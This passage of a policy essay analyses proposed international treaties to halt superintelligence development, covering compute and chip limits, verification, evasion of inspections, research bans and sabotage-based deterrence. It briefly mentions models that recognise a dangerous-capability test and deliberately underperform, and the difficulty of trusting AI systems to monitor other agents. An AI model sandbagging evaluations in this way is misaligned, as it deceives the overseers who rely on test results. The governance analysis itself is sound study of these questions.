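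Hausenloy and colleagues would restrict who may build advanced AI more than what anyone may build. Their laboratory would work on an isolated network in a neutral place, perhaps Singapore. It would begin with narrow scientific systems, such as ones for medical research, share the results with all members, and move on to general-purpose systems only if these proved safe enough. *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) pairs the laboratory with a worldwide cap, so that its researchers would not have to race anyone. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that putting everything in one place could slow safety research, and suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories as an alternative.

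A monopoly preserves more of AI's benefits than a plain ban, but it raises Forethought's worry about coups. If the laboratory's own system went wrong, no outside project of similar ability could help contain it. Bilge's upper ceiling partly addresses this problem because it would bind the laboratory too. The ceiling is slightly above common estimates of the computation OpenAI used for GPT-4, released in 2023. *Urging an International AI Treaty*, an open letter, calls for a similar mix of falling limits, a joint laboratory, and public access to models safely below the limits.

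### An agreement between two powers

The agreement by Scher and colleagues is the most detailed of the five. An Executive Council would govern it. The United States and China would be the council's only members at first, though they could admit others, and each member would have a veto. A technical body under the council would do the daily work. In the annotated draft, by contrast, the five permanent members of the UN Security Council would share power with ten elected countries, and a majority could outvote any of them.

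Scher and colleagues chose the smaller council because the two countries lead in AI and because fewer members can change the rules faster. They also see the need for consensus as a protection, since neither country could relax the limits alone. The same requirement would keep either country from tightening them alone. The head of the technical body could lower a limit in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both countries approved it. Any fixed limit gets weaker as training methods improve, so a deadlock in the council would gradually loosen the agreement.

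Anyone could train a model with less than 10²² FLOP without needing approval. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would have to hand over the training code, give officials supervised access to the data and use only methods on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to agree in writing before the run began. The annotated draft would instead have let the developer go ahead if the agency did not reply within 30 days. Above 10²⁴, training would be illegal, although the technical body could make exceptions for purposes such as safety tests, medical technology and self-driving cars.

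Training a model with 20 billion adjustable numbers on about 8 trillion fragments of text takes roughly 10²⁴ FLOP, by the usual rule of six FLOP per number per fragment. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about three times as much for its V3 model, which was near the leading edge in 2025. Scher and colleagues deliberately set the limit below that. They admit that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and think setting the limit too high would do far more harm than setting it too low.

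A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP would cover post-training, meaning any further training of a model after its main run. It would apply to every model that existed when the agreement took effect. Many companies have published models that anyone can download, so no government could stop people from using them, but Scher and colleagues think governments could prevent anyone from greatly improving them.

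The agreement would also ban keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored site, where one H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and a well-funded university laboratory might own roughly that many. The limit is twice the number that Yudkowsky and Soares treat as clearly safe in their book. A single rack of Nvidia's later GB200 chips would exceed the limit. Countries would have 120 days to find all clusters above the limit and bring them under monitoring. Big data centres could stay where they were, remain privately owned and keep running existing AI services.

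### The arithmetic of sixteen chips

Under the chip rule, an unmonitored cluster could easily break the reporting rule but would take years to break the main training ban. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and a well-run training job might achieve half of that, so sixteen chips would manage about 8 × 10¹⁵ per second. They would reach the reporting threshold of 10²² FLOP in about 14 days and the ban's threshold of 10²⁴ in about four years. A data centre with 100,000 H100s would reach 10²⁴ in less than six hours.

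Scher and colleagues give times half as long, 7.3 days and two years, because they assume 8-bit arithmetic, which the chip does twice as fast. Either way, the post-training limit is less secure than the main one, because sixteen chips would reach 10²³ in about five months with 16-bit arithmetic and in less than three with 8-bit.

These times hold only while training methods stay the same. Scher and colleagues rely on a 2024 estimate that the methods become three times as efficient each year. If that trend continued, the limits would protect for only a few years against a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today.

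| Years from now | FLOP needed for the same model | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 4 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 16 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 5 months |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 54 days |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 18 days |

If efficiency tripled each year, the requirement would drop about 100-fold in 4.2 years, to below 10²². A developer could then train the model in two weeks on unmonitored chips without having to report it. The same drop would take 6.6 years if efficiency only doubled each year, and two years if it rose tenfold each year.

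The limit may no longer have the margin its drafters gave it. If the trend held through 2026, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP at the end of the year could match one that took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP a year earlier, the amount DeepSeek-V3 needed.

All the drafts allow the limits to be lowered. Miotti and Wasil would have countries meet at least once a year to review theirs. But to keep pace with a threefold yearly improvement, the two countries would have to cut the 16-chip limit to about five after one year and to fewer than two after two years. Within a few more years they would be regulating home computers, which Scher and colleagues doubt is possible and consider morally undesirable.

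### A ban on research

Scher and colleagues therefore want to slow the improvement itself by restricting research. They call this "controversial and normally a bad idea", but see no other way to make the limits last. The restrictions would cover research on better methods for training general-purpose AI, ways to spread training over many small sites, more efficient AI chips, and better ways to make them. Officials would sort this research into a monitored category and a banned one. Countries could not fund, host, teach or publish anything in the banned category.

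The rule on distributed training shows how the research ban and the limits depend on each other. Forty-eight clusters of 16 H100s, working together with no loss of efficiency, would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a month. Connecting them to do this would already break the chip rule, and slow links between distant sites currently make it hard to do well. Research that solved this problem would make cheating more practical and harder to detect.

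The steady trend is also an average, and a single idea can produce a much larger jump. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, by itself cut the computation needed by a factor of about 7.2, which is nearly two years of progress at the ordinary rate. They worry that another such idea could arrive with little warning, or that a very different approach to AI could succeed with very few chips.

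The annotated draft would have restricted almost any work that made AI more capable or cheaper to develop or use, and all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. Scher and colleagues narrowed this to work that would "materially advance toward ASI [artificial superintelligence] or undermine verification". They explicitly permit research on particular uses, such as drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks.

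That exemption makes the ban much less burdensome, but the transformer might have qualified for it. "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 Google paper that introduced the transformer, presented it mainly as a way to translate between languages, which is a particular use. Once the paper was published, anyone could copy the design, so an official reviewing the research proposal would have had to notice beforehand that it could also power general-purpose AI.

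Scher and colleagues cite the precedent of a 1946 American law that makes information about the design of nuclear weapons secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out. Courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case. The precedent shows that a democracy can pass such a law, but gives less reason to think one would work for AI. Most nuclear knowledge in 1946 was inside one government programme, while textbooks and free software already contain much of what an AI researcher needs.

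The agreement mainly restricts training and would let people run existing models for most purposes, which is a problem if those models can do AI research. Scher and colleagues allowed this because the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence. That assumption was harder to believe by December 2026, when AI wrote most of the code at the leading companies. They expected this difficulty, and warned that an agreement made later would have to control inference too, with more intrusive inspections. If their assumption no longer holds, the agreement's rules on running existing models are already out of date.

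### Gains that a training limit misses

A model can improve a good deal after its main training run, and a FLOP limit covers only some of this improvement. Developers disagree about what to count. Scholefield and colleagues note that some would count only the main run, while others would include post-training and inference.

Scher and colleagues count every process that changes a model's weights, so post-training has a limit. But their definitions leave unclear whether the compute from several runs on the same model is added together. If it is not, somebody with 16 H100s could do a run of just under 10²² FLOP every two weeks without having to report any of them. After a year the total would be about 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP, well above the post-training limit. The drafters could easily fix this by counting the total for each model and its successors, though inspectors would then need to know a model's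 whole history.

Other gains require no training. Since 2024 developers have had considerable success with models that reason at length before they answer. A model with 20 billion numbers uses about 4 × 10¹³ FLOP to write a thousand fragments. If it works through a million fragments, it uses a thousand times as much and may solve problems that it would otherwise get wrong. Better instructions, or software that lets the model use tools, can also help. None of these methods adds to the model's training total.

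Existing models can also write training material for new ones. A company might use a large model, which is legal because it predates the agreement, to produce millions of worked solutions and then train a small model on them. On a plain reading of the agreement, only the computation used to train the small model counts towards the limit, although much of its ability came from the large one. For runs above 10²² FLOP, officials could leave this method off their approved list. They could not block it in smaller runs unless they treated the method as restricted research.

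Counting all inference as well would not solve the problem. A popular chatbot can use more computation answering questions than its makers used to train it, so the total would reflect how many customers it has more than how capable it is. A limit on the computation for each task would track capability better, but a user could evade it by splitting one task into many. Scher and colleagues accept that models that improve with longer reasoning could undermine an agreement on training, and they treat this as a reason to act soon.

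### Three ways to define superintelligence

The drafts use FLOP as a stand-in for superintelligence, which is harder to define in law. A treaty could define it by what a system can do, by the scale of its training, or by the danger it presents, but each definition would wrongly include some systems and exclude others.

| Definition | Wrongly catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Capability: matches or exceeds people at a wide range of tasks | Some general-purpose assistants already on sale in 2026 | A program that is superhuman at hacking and persuasion but poor at most other things |
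| Scale: more than 10²⁴ FLOP of training | ESM3, a 2024 model for designing proteins, which took slightly more than that | A general model trained with 9 × 10²³ FLOP and methods three years better than today's |
| Danger: able to destroy humanity | A superintelligence whose makers really had solved alignment | A machine able to take permanent control while leaving people alive |

Miotti and Wasil propose banning AGI, which they define as AI with human-level performance at a wide variety of intellectual tasks, and superintelligence, which exceeds human performance "in most or all domains". The first definition arguably covers products that millions of people use. The second is less likely to cover them, but it doesn't apply until a system is better than people at most things, and a system might need to be better at only a few to take over. They also propose banning "other forms of highly dangerous"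 AI, which closes this gap but requires someone to decide which systems qualify.

A capability test also comes too late to prevent a training run. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* says in its commentary that limiting capability would be preferable, but that no one can reliably predict what a new model will be able to do. Test results are also hard to interpret. Scholefield and colleagues describe an argument by a researcher named Righetti that a model which fails a test of dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, while one that passes may still be harmless. A model that can answer questions about biology, for example, may be far from able to help a novice make a weapon. Failing a test is weaker evidence of safety when a model can recognise the test and deliberately underperform.

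Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI whose superhuman abilities would let it "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". This captures what they fear, but a court could hardly apply it, because whether a machine could destroy humanity depends partly on the world around it. Better vaccines or stronger computer security might mean that a system no longer met the definition, even though the system itself hadn't changed. The definition also leaves out AI that could dominate humanity without destroying it. Sanders and Casar's bill is better on this point because it also covers the ability to disempower humanity.

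In practice, the danger definition would rarely decide a case, because Scher and colleagues add a legal presumption that anyone who exceeds the limits on AI development without permission is aiming for superintelligence. Baruch's plan for atomic energy had a similar rule. The presumption would burden people with innocent reasons for a large training run. A company that trained the next ESM3 without permission would be presumed to be trying to build superintelligence. To get permission, it would have to apply for an exemption, which either the American or the Chinese government could refuse.

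A scale limit is the crudest of the three, but it is the only one that a developer can apply before starting. Most of the drafts combine it with a wider definition, which gives officials a clear rule for ordinary cases and some authority over the rest. The combination does not help them recognise a small, efficient and dangerous model, and such a model would become easier to build each year that research continued.

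### Entering, lifting and leaving

Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to accept all this at once. They outline one possible path, which starts with a joint American and Chinese promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on targets such as power grids and hospitals. Both countries would also start tracking chips. Next they would open secure lines between officials and tell each other about major training runs in advance. They would negotiate limits and try out inspections only in the third stage, and put the full agreement into force in the fourth. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) adds that a near miss or a surge of public support could speed up the process.

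Most arms treaties grew out of such small steps, so the path is diplomatically plausible. But it fits poorly with the drafters' own arithmetic, because the first two stages would forbid no training. If those stages took three years and algorithms kept improving threefold a year, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would by then do what takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ today. The countries would then have to choose a much lower limit than the one in the text, and there would be many more chips to find.

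The treaties on germs and gas have nothing like the last two stages. Countries would use the halt to work on alignment, unemployment and the concentration of power, and would then build superintelligence safely. The ban would therefore be temporary, though it might last decades. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it once alignment researchers have a years-long record of success, experts agree that their methods would work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse are in place. They would also want a single, globally monitored project to build the superintelligence. Miotti and Wasil would let their agency lift the cap if it had "compelling evidence" that it could build such systems safely.

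These conditions would be hard to meet under a ban. Methods that work on small models may fail on much more capable ones, and researchers could not find out without training some of the more capable models. The exemption for safety tests might allow a few supervised training runs, but each would carry some of the risk that the agreement is meant to prevent. No article sets a test for lifting the ban, so the council's members would have to agree on when to lift it.

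A country could also leave. Miotti and Wasil's treaty requires six months' notice and a statement of reasons, and lets the country keep its chips. With 100,000 H100s, it could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the limit, within 23 days of its notice expiring. Scher and colleagues require twelve months' notice, during which the country would have to ship its large clusters and chip-making equipment abroad or destroy them under supervision. Even after withdrawing, it would not regain the legal freedom to build superintelligence, and would remain open to sanctions, and as a last resort to attack, if it tried. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this goes further than the withdrawal terms they found in earlier treaties, and that similar threats did not stop North Korea.

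## How could compliance be checked and enforced?

A country that gives up training more powerful AI models will want to know that its rivals have done the same. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the checking into three tasks: tracking new AI chips from the factory, finding the chips that already exist, and making sure that monitored chips do nothing forbidden. They compared eight proposals and concluded that the search for existing chips would fail first. As better methods let fewer chips do the same work, inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller sites.

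Several of the plans use a scheme from *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023). (Chinchilla was a language model made by the AI company DeepMind.) Each AI chip would occasionally save a copy of the model it was training. Developers would keep records detailed enough to show inspectors how a training run had produced those copies. Governments would monitor the chip supply chain so that nobody could build up a large stock of untracked chips. The scheme would not apply to home computers.

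Inspectors could learn a lot from a few saved copies because a large training run uses many chips at once. If 1,000 of a country's 100,000 registered chips were used for a forbidden run, an inspector who examined 300 at random would have a 95 percent chance of picking at least one of the 1,000. The method can't detect training on chips that the inspector doesn't know about.

### From the factory to the scrapyard

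New AI chips are easiest to track during manufacture, because so few companies make them. An AI chip needs a processor from TSMC and high-bandwidth memory, nearly all of which comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Scher and colleagues estimate that two or three plants can make the type of processor that most AI chips use. These companies keep sales records, and the American government licenses exports, but no international inspectors work in the plants. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes using inspectors, cameras, stock audits and staff interviews there. A 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union allowed similar inspections. For 13 years, each country's inspectors could watch the gates of the other's former missile factories and sometimes X-ray the vehicles that came out.

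China is building its own supply chain for AI chips. Epoch AI, a research group, expects Nvidia's lead over Huawei in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. Huawei would still be far behind, but it sells hundreds of thousands of chips, so a treaty that restricts clusters of more than 16 would have to cover it. Inspectors would need the same access in China as in Taiwan. A secret factory is a smaller worry for now, since Koopmanschap and Barten think one able to make leading AI chips would be too large and complex to hide during construction.

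After manufacture, each chip would go into a register. Under Scher and colleagues' agreement, countries would update their registers at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chip, so that inspectors could watch. A chip could also help prove its location by using a secret key stored inside it to sign a reply to a trusted computer. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the computer's request, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the computer, because no signal travels faster than light. But anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that tracking existing chips this way would require a software update, which owners could decline.

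Once chips reach a declared site, inspectors could use cameras and seals and count the chips, much as the IAEA monitors nuclear plants. If they couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect chips at monitored sites to remain controllable even if all the more sophisticated methods fail. This is true only while the host government cooperates, because inspectors can only give a warning for others to act on. A government that expelled them could switch the chips back on, and a large site could pass the ban's threshold within hours.

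Scher and colleagues would also allow lighter, more automated inspection at military and intelligence sites. Governments would probably insist on this, but those are the sites where a rival would most suspect a secret project.

Proving what a chip computed is the hardest step, because the owner's code, data and models are valuable secrets. With Shavit's records, an inspector could start from one saved copy of a model, repeat the training steps that supposedly led to a later copy, and see whether the results match. Both sides would have to trust the computer used for this check, because the owner could rig its own computer and would fear that the inspector's might steal the model. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes a special data centre that both countries have examined, together with monitoring hardware at ordinary sites.

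*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes ways to monitor chips from outside. Devices on the network cables could record the data that chips exchange. Power meters could show how hard the chips are working, and inspectors could check whether the declared jobs account for all the work. If the declared jobs should keep a cluster 60 percent busy and the meters indicate 90 percent, a third of the work is undeclared. Some of these methods could be used with existing chips, whereas security features inside the chips might require owners to replace old ones. *AI Verification*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests measuring the faint radiation that a computer gives off as it runs code, but adds that such methods need more research.

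A cruder method, using slow cables between chips, might be ready sooner. With the training methods of 2025, chips exchanged far more data when training a model than when running one, so slow cables would let a data centre run a chatbot but make it very hard to train one. This would stop working if researchers found ways to train over slow connections, which is one reason the agreement would ban that research.

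Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that states could not yet verify compliance with rules about computation in data centres, but could do so after five years of serious effort. They deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, such as that developers would learn to spread training over many sites with little loss of efficiency. Baker and colleagues also think the technical methods could work eventually, but expect that cheats could get around them until research has advanced considerably. Scher and colleagues estimated that secure monitoring built into chips was two to five years away, and knew of little recent progress. A treaty signed before these methods are ready would depend on inspectors stationed in data centres or on shutting the chips down.

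A chip at the end of its life would still count as working until inspectors certified its destruction, and nobody could salvage its parts without permission. Destroying a chip is easy, but keeping track of large numbers of them is harder. If 5 percent of a million chips failed each year, inspectors would have to account for 50,000. If they lost track of one in a hundred, 500 chips would be missing, enough for 31 clusters of 16.

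### Finding chips that nobody declared

Factory controls don't cover chips already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced about 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but has identified the buildings that house only 15 percent. Epoch AI was looking for large sites and using public information, so governments with legal powers and spies could do much better, though they would still have many chips to find. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's total at between 558,000 and 2.8 million H100-equivalents, depending mainly on how much of the stock is idle at any time. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

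The search would begin with sales records, which show who first bought the chips but may not show where they are now. Electricity use could also help locate a large site, since 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts, including cooling, and need substations and power lines that are visible in satellite images. But sixteen H100s draw roughly 16 kilowatts, which would not look unusual in a large shop or workshop. Technicians who installed the cooling or dealers who sold the servers could act as informants, and police could pose as buyers to catch people selling chips illegally.

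Scher and colleagues set out a timetable that starts with the biggest clusters. The training times below assume 16-bit arithmetic at half the chips' maximum speed.

| Cluster size in H100-equivalents | Authorities should have found it by | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Most useful clues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Day 1 | 6 hours | Satellites, power use, sales records |
| 10,000 | Day 1 | 2 days | The same |
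| 1,000 | Day 10 | 23 days | Sales records, interviews, inspections |
| 100 | Day 100 | 8 months | Sales records, black-market monitoring, informants |
| 16 | Year 2 | 4 years | The same, with less confidence |

The timetable conflicts with the text of the agreement, which gives countries 120 days to find every cluster above the limit. The timetable also leaves time for cheating on a smaller scale. A cluster of 100 chips could complete four post-training runs of 10²³ FLOP before day 100, at 23 days per run.

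A country might instead spread a forbidden run over many tiny sites. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) estimates that about 235,000 places in the United States use enough electricity to hide a 16-chip cluster. Its example run would need 130 such clusters to finish within two years. If inspectors chose places at random, each visit would have a 1 in 1,800 chance of finding a cluster. They would need about 5,400 visits, or 2,700 a year, for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. That is nearly as many visits a year as the IAEA makes worldwide, but a large country could afford them.

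The United States could carry out those inspections itself, but China would have little reason to trust the results. Under the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues, foreign inspectors could make at most 20 surprise inspections a year in any one country. Forty random visits over two years would have only about a 2 percent chance of finding one of the 130 clusters, so inspectors would need good tips about where to look. Each inspection would also need the Executive Council's consent, so the United States or China could veto an inspection on its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention, their model for the agreement, does not give countries the right to refuse an inspection.

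Governments have failed to agree on the number of inspections before. In 1963 the United States wanted seven a year to check a ban on underground nuclear tests, and the Soviet Union offered three. According to War on the Rocks, both figures were political judgements about how much doubt to accept, and neither came from a technical expert. The treaty the two countries signed that year did not ban underground tests.

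### What outsiders could see at Horinger

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, shows how much people can learn about a large site from outside. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, started with the cooling equipment on the roofs. AI chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so the number, type and size of the cooling units indicate how much power the computers can use. They put this at 286 megawatts for four buildings. They left out a group of nearly identical buildings because those had too few cooling towers for powerful AI chips.

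Cottier and Bye then looked for signs that the buildings were in use. One image seemed to show water vapour over a cooling tower, and another showed coloured ghosts around fans, which meant that the blades were turning. Three of the four buildings appeared to be running. They used Huawei's estimated sales to work out which chips were probably inside, assuming four months between sale and use. Their estimate was about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, equivalent to roughly 81,000 H100s, with a 90 percent confidence range of 36,000 to 141,000.

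The width of that range hardly matters for deciding whether to inspect, because even 36,000 H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in less than 16 hours. Outsiders also had plenty of warning. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, builders began clearing the land in October 2023, and the first building was running by June 2025.

Huawei wasn't hiding anything, however. The work began with an official ceremony, and public announcements helped Epoch AI interpret the pictures. With a margin of error of tens of thousands of chips, someone could also remove several thousand without any change visible to a satellite. The images can't show whether the chips are being used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellites as one of several methods for checking AI agreements,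 which seems about right.

### The odds of catching a secret site

Several weak detection methods can be effective in combination. Suppose inspectors use sales records, power data, satellites and informants, and each has a 30 percent chance of exposing a secret site in a given year. If the four work independently, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 24 percent, so the chance that at least one exposes it is 76 percent. The chance that the site stays secret for three years is about 1.4 percent.

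The calculation depends heavily on the four methods being independent of one another. A site on a military base, with its own power supply and a loyal staff, might escape all four for related reasons. In the table, each method still catches 30 percent of sites on average, but some sites are harder to find than others.

| How the sites differ | Chance that at least one method catches a site in a year |
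|---|---|
| Each method has a 30% chance at every site | 76% |
| Each method has a 50% chance at half the sites and 10% at the rest | 64% |
| Each method has a 60% chance at half the sites and none at the rest | 49% |
| All four methods always succeed or fail together | 30% |

If inspectors can't see half the sites, their chance of catching a randomly chosen one never rises above 50 percent, however long they wait. But a government that knew which kind of site inspectors couldn't see would build that kind, and the chance of catching it would be close to zero.

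Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification as "largely independent". Three rely on hardware: security features inside chips, network taps, and sensors such as power meters. The others are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. These have different technical weaknesses, but whistleblowing, interviews and much intelligence work all depend on somebody being willing to talk. A country that frightened its staff into silence would weaken all three at once. Inspectors could test for shared blind spots by having a friendly government hide a practice site and seeing which methods found it.

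Using more methods also produces more false alarms. If power monitoring wrongly flagged 1 percent of those 235,000 American sites, inspectors would have 2,350 compliant sites to visit.

### Checking what researchers do

Limits on research are the hardest part of the agreement to check. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible methods, some of which are not ready for use. Scher, who helped write the draft agreement, cites a study which found that developers had worked out around half of the ideas behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters of that size. The agreement would let anyone keep up to 16 H100s without monitoring, so a researcher could make many such discoveries on legal equipment.

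Inspectors would have a better chance of detecting forbidden research at the next stage. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a researcher eventually needs more chips to find out which are worth using. Inspectors could also look for signs of forbidden research in approved training runs, such as an unfamiliar method or a model that performs better than expected.

The other methods concern people. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical, so inspectors could interview most of the critical ones. The interviews could reveal a gap in somebody's account of the past year, or that several experts had left for the same unnamed employer. Resident auditors could work inside AI companies, as American nuclear inspectors have done at power plants since 1978. Scher and colleagues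 also discuss software that monitors researchers' work computers, and lie detectors, though scientists haven't shown that lie detectors are reliable for screening. Measures like these would heavily burden people who had done nothing wrong.

Whistleblowers need a safe way to report and a reason to take the risk. Scher's model for this is an American programme for financial crime, which gives informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. For people in authoritarian countries, asylum for the whole family might matter more than money. Larger secret projects are also more likely to be exposed. If each member of a team has a 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of exposure that year is 63 percent for a team of 100 and 18 percent for a team of 20.

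AI is making such small teams more practical, because a secret project could use it to replace many of the people who might reveal the project. Scher notes that AI systems are easier to copy and harder to find than human researchers, but that monitoring them closely raises fewer legal and moral objections. Inspectors could, for example, have one AI system review code written by people or other systems. They would need to trust the reviewer, which METR found difficult when it used AI models to investigate the agents at OpenAI.

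A ban could still be useful even if some people evaded it. Scher guesses that making the research illegal would cut the effort devoted to it to between 1 and 10 percent of its former level. If progress slowed in proportion, a 100-fold improvement in training efficiency that would have taken about four years would take at least 40. The guess is very rough, though, and progress may not slow in proportion to effort, because a small group could still have one very good idea and AI systems could replace the researchers who quit.

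### Trade controls and sanctions

Finding a violation is useful only if other countries respond to it. The mildest response is to restrict trade. Members of Scher and colleagues' agreement would normally refuse to sell AI chips or the machines that make them to countries outside it, which would also give those countries a reason to join. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029, which suggests how much such controls can matter.

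But trade controls work slowly. A country that has already bought its chips can use them for several years, and a forbidden training run may take days. The controls also do little against a country that makes its own chips, and smugglers get around them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adds that it would be hard to design shared export controls that would survive one member abandoning them.

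If the Executive Council found a country in violation, it could demand more monitoring, make the country give up hardware or call for sanctions. But the United States and China could each veto a finding against itself, so the formal penalties would apply mainly to other members. The two most important members would have to rely on what they could do to each other.

*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* points out that how good detection has to be depends on what a cheat expects to gain or lose. A rational government cheats only if the chance of being caught, multiplied by the penalty, is less than the chance of escaping, multiplied by the gain. If the chance of detection is 76 percent, a penalty about a third the size of the gain is enough to deter cheating. At 49 percent the penalty has to be slightly larger than the gain, and at 30 percent more than twice as large.

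The rule works less well for superintelligence. A government might believe that success would put it beyond punishment, and then no sanction would seem large enough. If it expected to lose control of the machine, it would see no gain in building it and would not need to be deterred. Leaders' beliefs about the risk of losing control may therefore matter more than the size of the penalty.

### The threat of sabotage or force

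Scher and colleagues' agreement would, as a last resort, let a member sabotage another country's AI project with cyberattacks, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. The attacker would have to announce its purpose, its targets and the conditions on which it would stop. Other members would promise not to treat a proportionate attack as an act of aggression. The draft cites several precedents, including the Stuxnet computer attack on Iran's uranium centrifuges, the bombing of Iraq in 1998 and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. None of those attacks was on a country with nuclear weapons. It is hard to believe that the United States or China would let the other bomb its data centres because a treaty allowed it.

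In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that such threats could keep the peace without a treaty. Hendrycks directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI before becoming Meta's AI chief. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one country seemed close to dominating the others through AI, or to losing control of its AI, its rivals would sabotage its AI project. They could start with spying and covert interference, move on to open cyberattacks on data centres or power supplies, and finally use missiles. Because each country would expect this, none would gain much by racing ahead.

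Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think this already describes the position of the great powers, since data centres are large, fragile and hard to defend. They want governments to make it more stable by explaining in advance how they would respond, building data centres away from cities and letting rivals see more of what they are doing. The idea is attractive because it doesn't require trust or a signed agreement, and it would still apply if a treaty collapsed.

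Critics have questioned whether governments could get enough information for this to work. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, argued in 2025 that progress in AI is much harder to observe than Hendrycks and his co-authors assume. At Horinger, for example, outsiders could measure the building but couldn't see what its chips were computing. Improvements to algorithms also leave no physical structure to observe. A government with poor information might miss a dangerous project or attack a harmless one.

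Another difficulty is deciding when to attack. A nuclear strike is unmistakable, but a country could approach superintelligence through many small improvements, none of which seems worth a war. Hendrycks and a colleague, Adam Khoja, replied that deterrence has long worked with some ambiguity, and that the main thing to deter is a runaway in which AI takes over the research on its successors. David Abecassis, a co-author of the draft agreement, has argued for drawing the line earlier, because a runaway might leave too little time to respond. Governments would probably find even this line hard to apply. One of Google DeepMind's leaders said in November 2026 that recursive self-improvement was already a major factor in the company's gains, and no government has publicly treated that as grounds for sabotage.

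Sabotage might also fail, or start a war. Developers can keep copies of a model elsewhere and restart an interrupted run, so an attack on one site may only delay them. They could also respond by building underground or spreading their chips over more sites, which would make inspection harder. The victim might retaliate against the attacker's data centres or other targets. Mutual assured destruction deterred attacks because each side could retaliate after being hit. Deterrence by sabotage requires a country to strike before the danger is certain, which gives it a reason to act early on weak evidence. Hugo de Garis's artilect war raised the same problem.

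Inspection could make such a mistake less likely. A government that wrongly suspected a rival of a secret project could ask to see the site, and the agreement would require the rival to open it within 24 hours of the council's approval. Without inspectors, the suspicious government would have to judge from satellite pictures, intercepted messages and reports from its spies.

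## Would a treaty do more good than the alternatives?

Companies and governments can race to build a machine that all of them consider dangerous, because each fears that another will build it first. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman used a simple mathematical model to examine how cautious the competitors in such a race would remain.

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has an ability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its ability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 70 percent chance of success and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1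 minus its "enmity", e. At an enmity of 0, a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

Suppose that none of the n teams knows any team's ability, including its own, and that one team cuts its safety by a small amount, d. Its chance of winning rises by d/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing, so its expected gain is s × e × d/µ. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut makes a disaster more likely by d, so its expected loss is d/n. The gain and the loss balance when s = µ/(e × n), so all the teams settle on that level of safety, or on complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. With µ set at 1, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster.

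| Competitors | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
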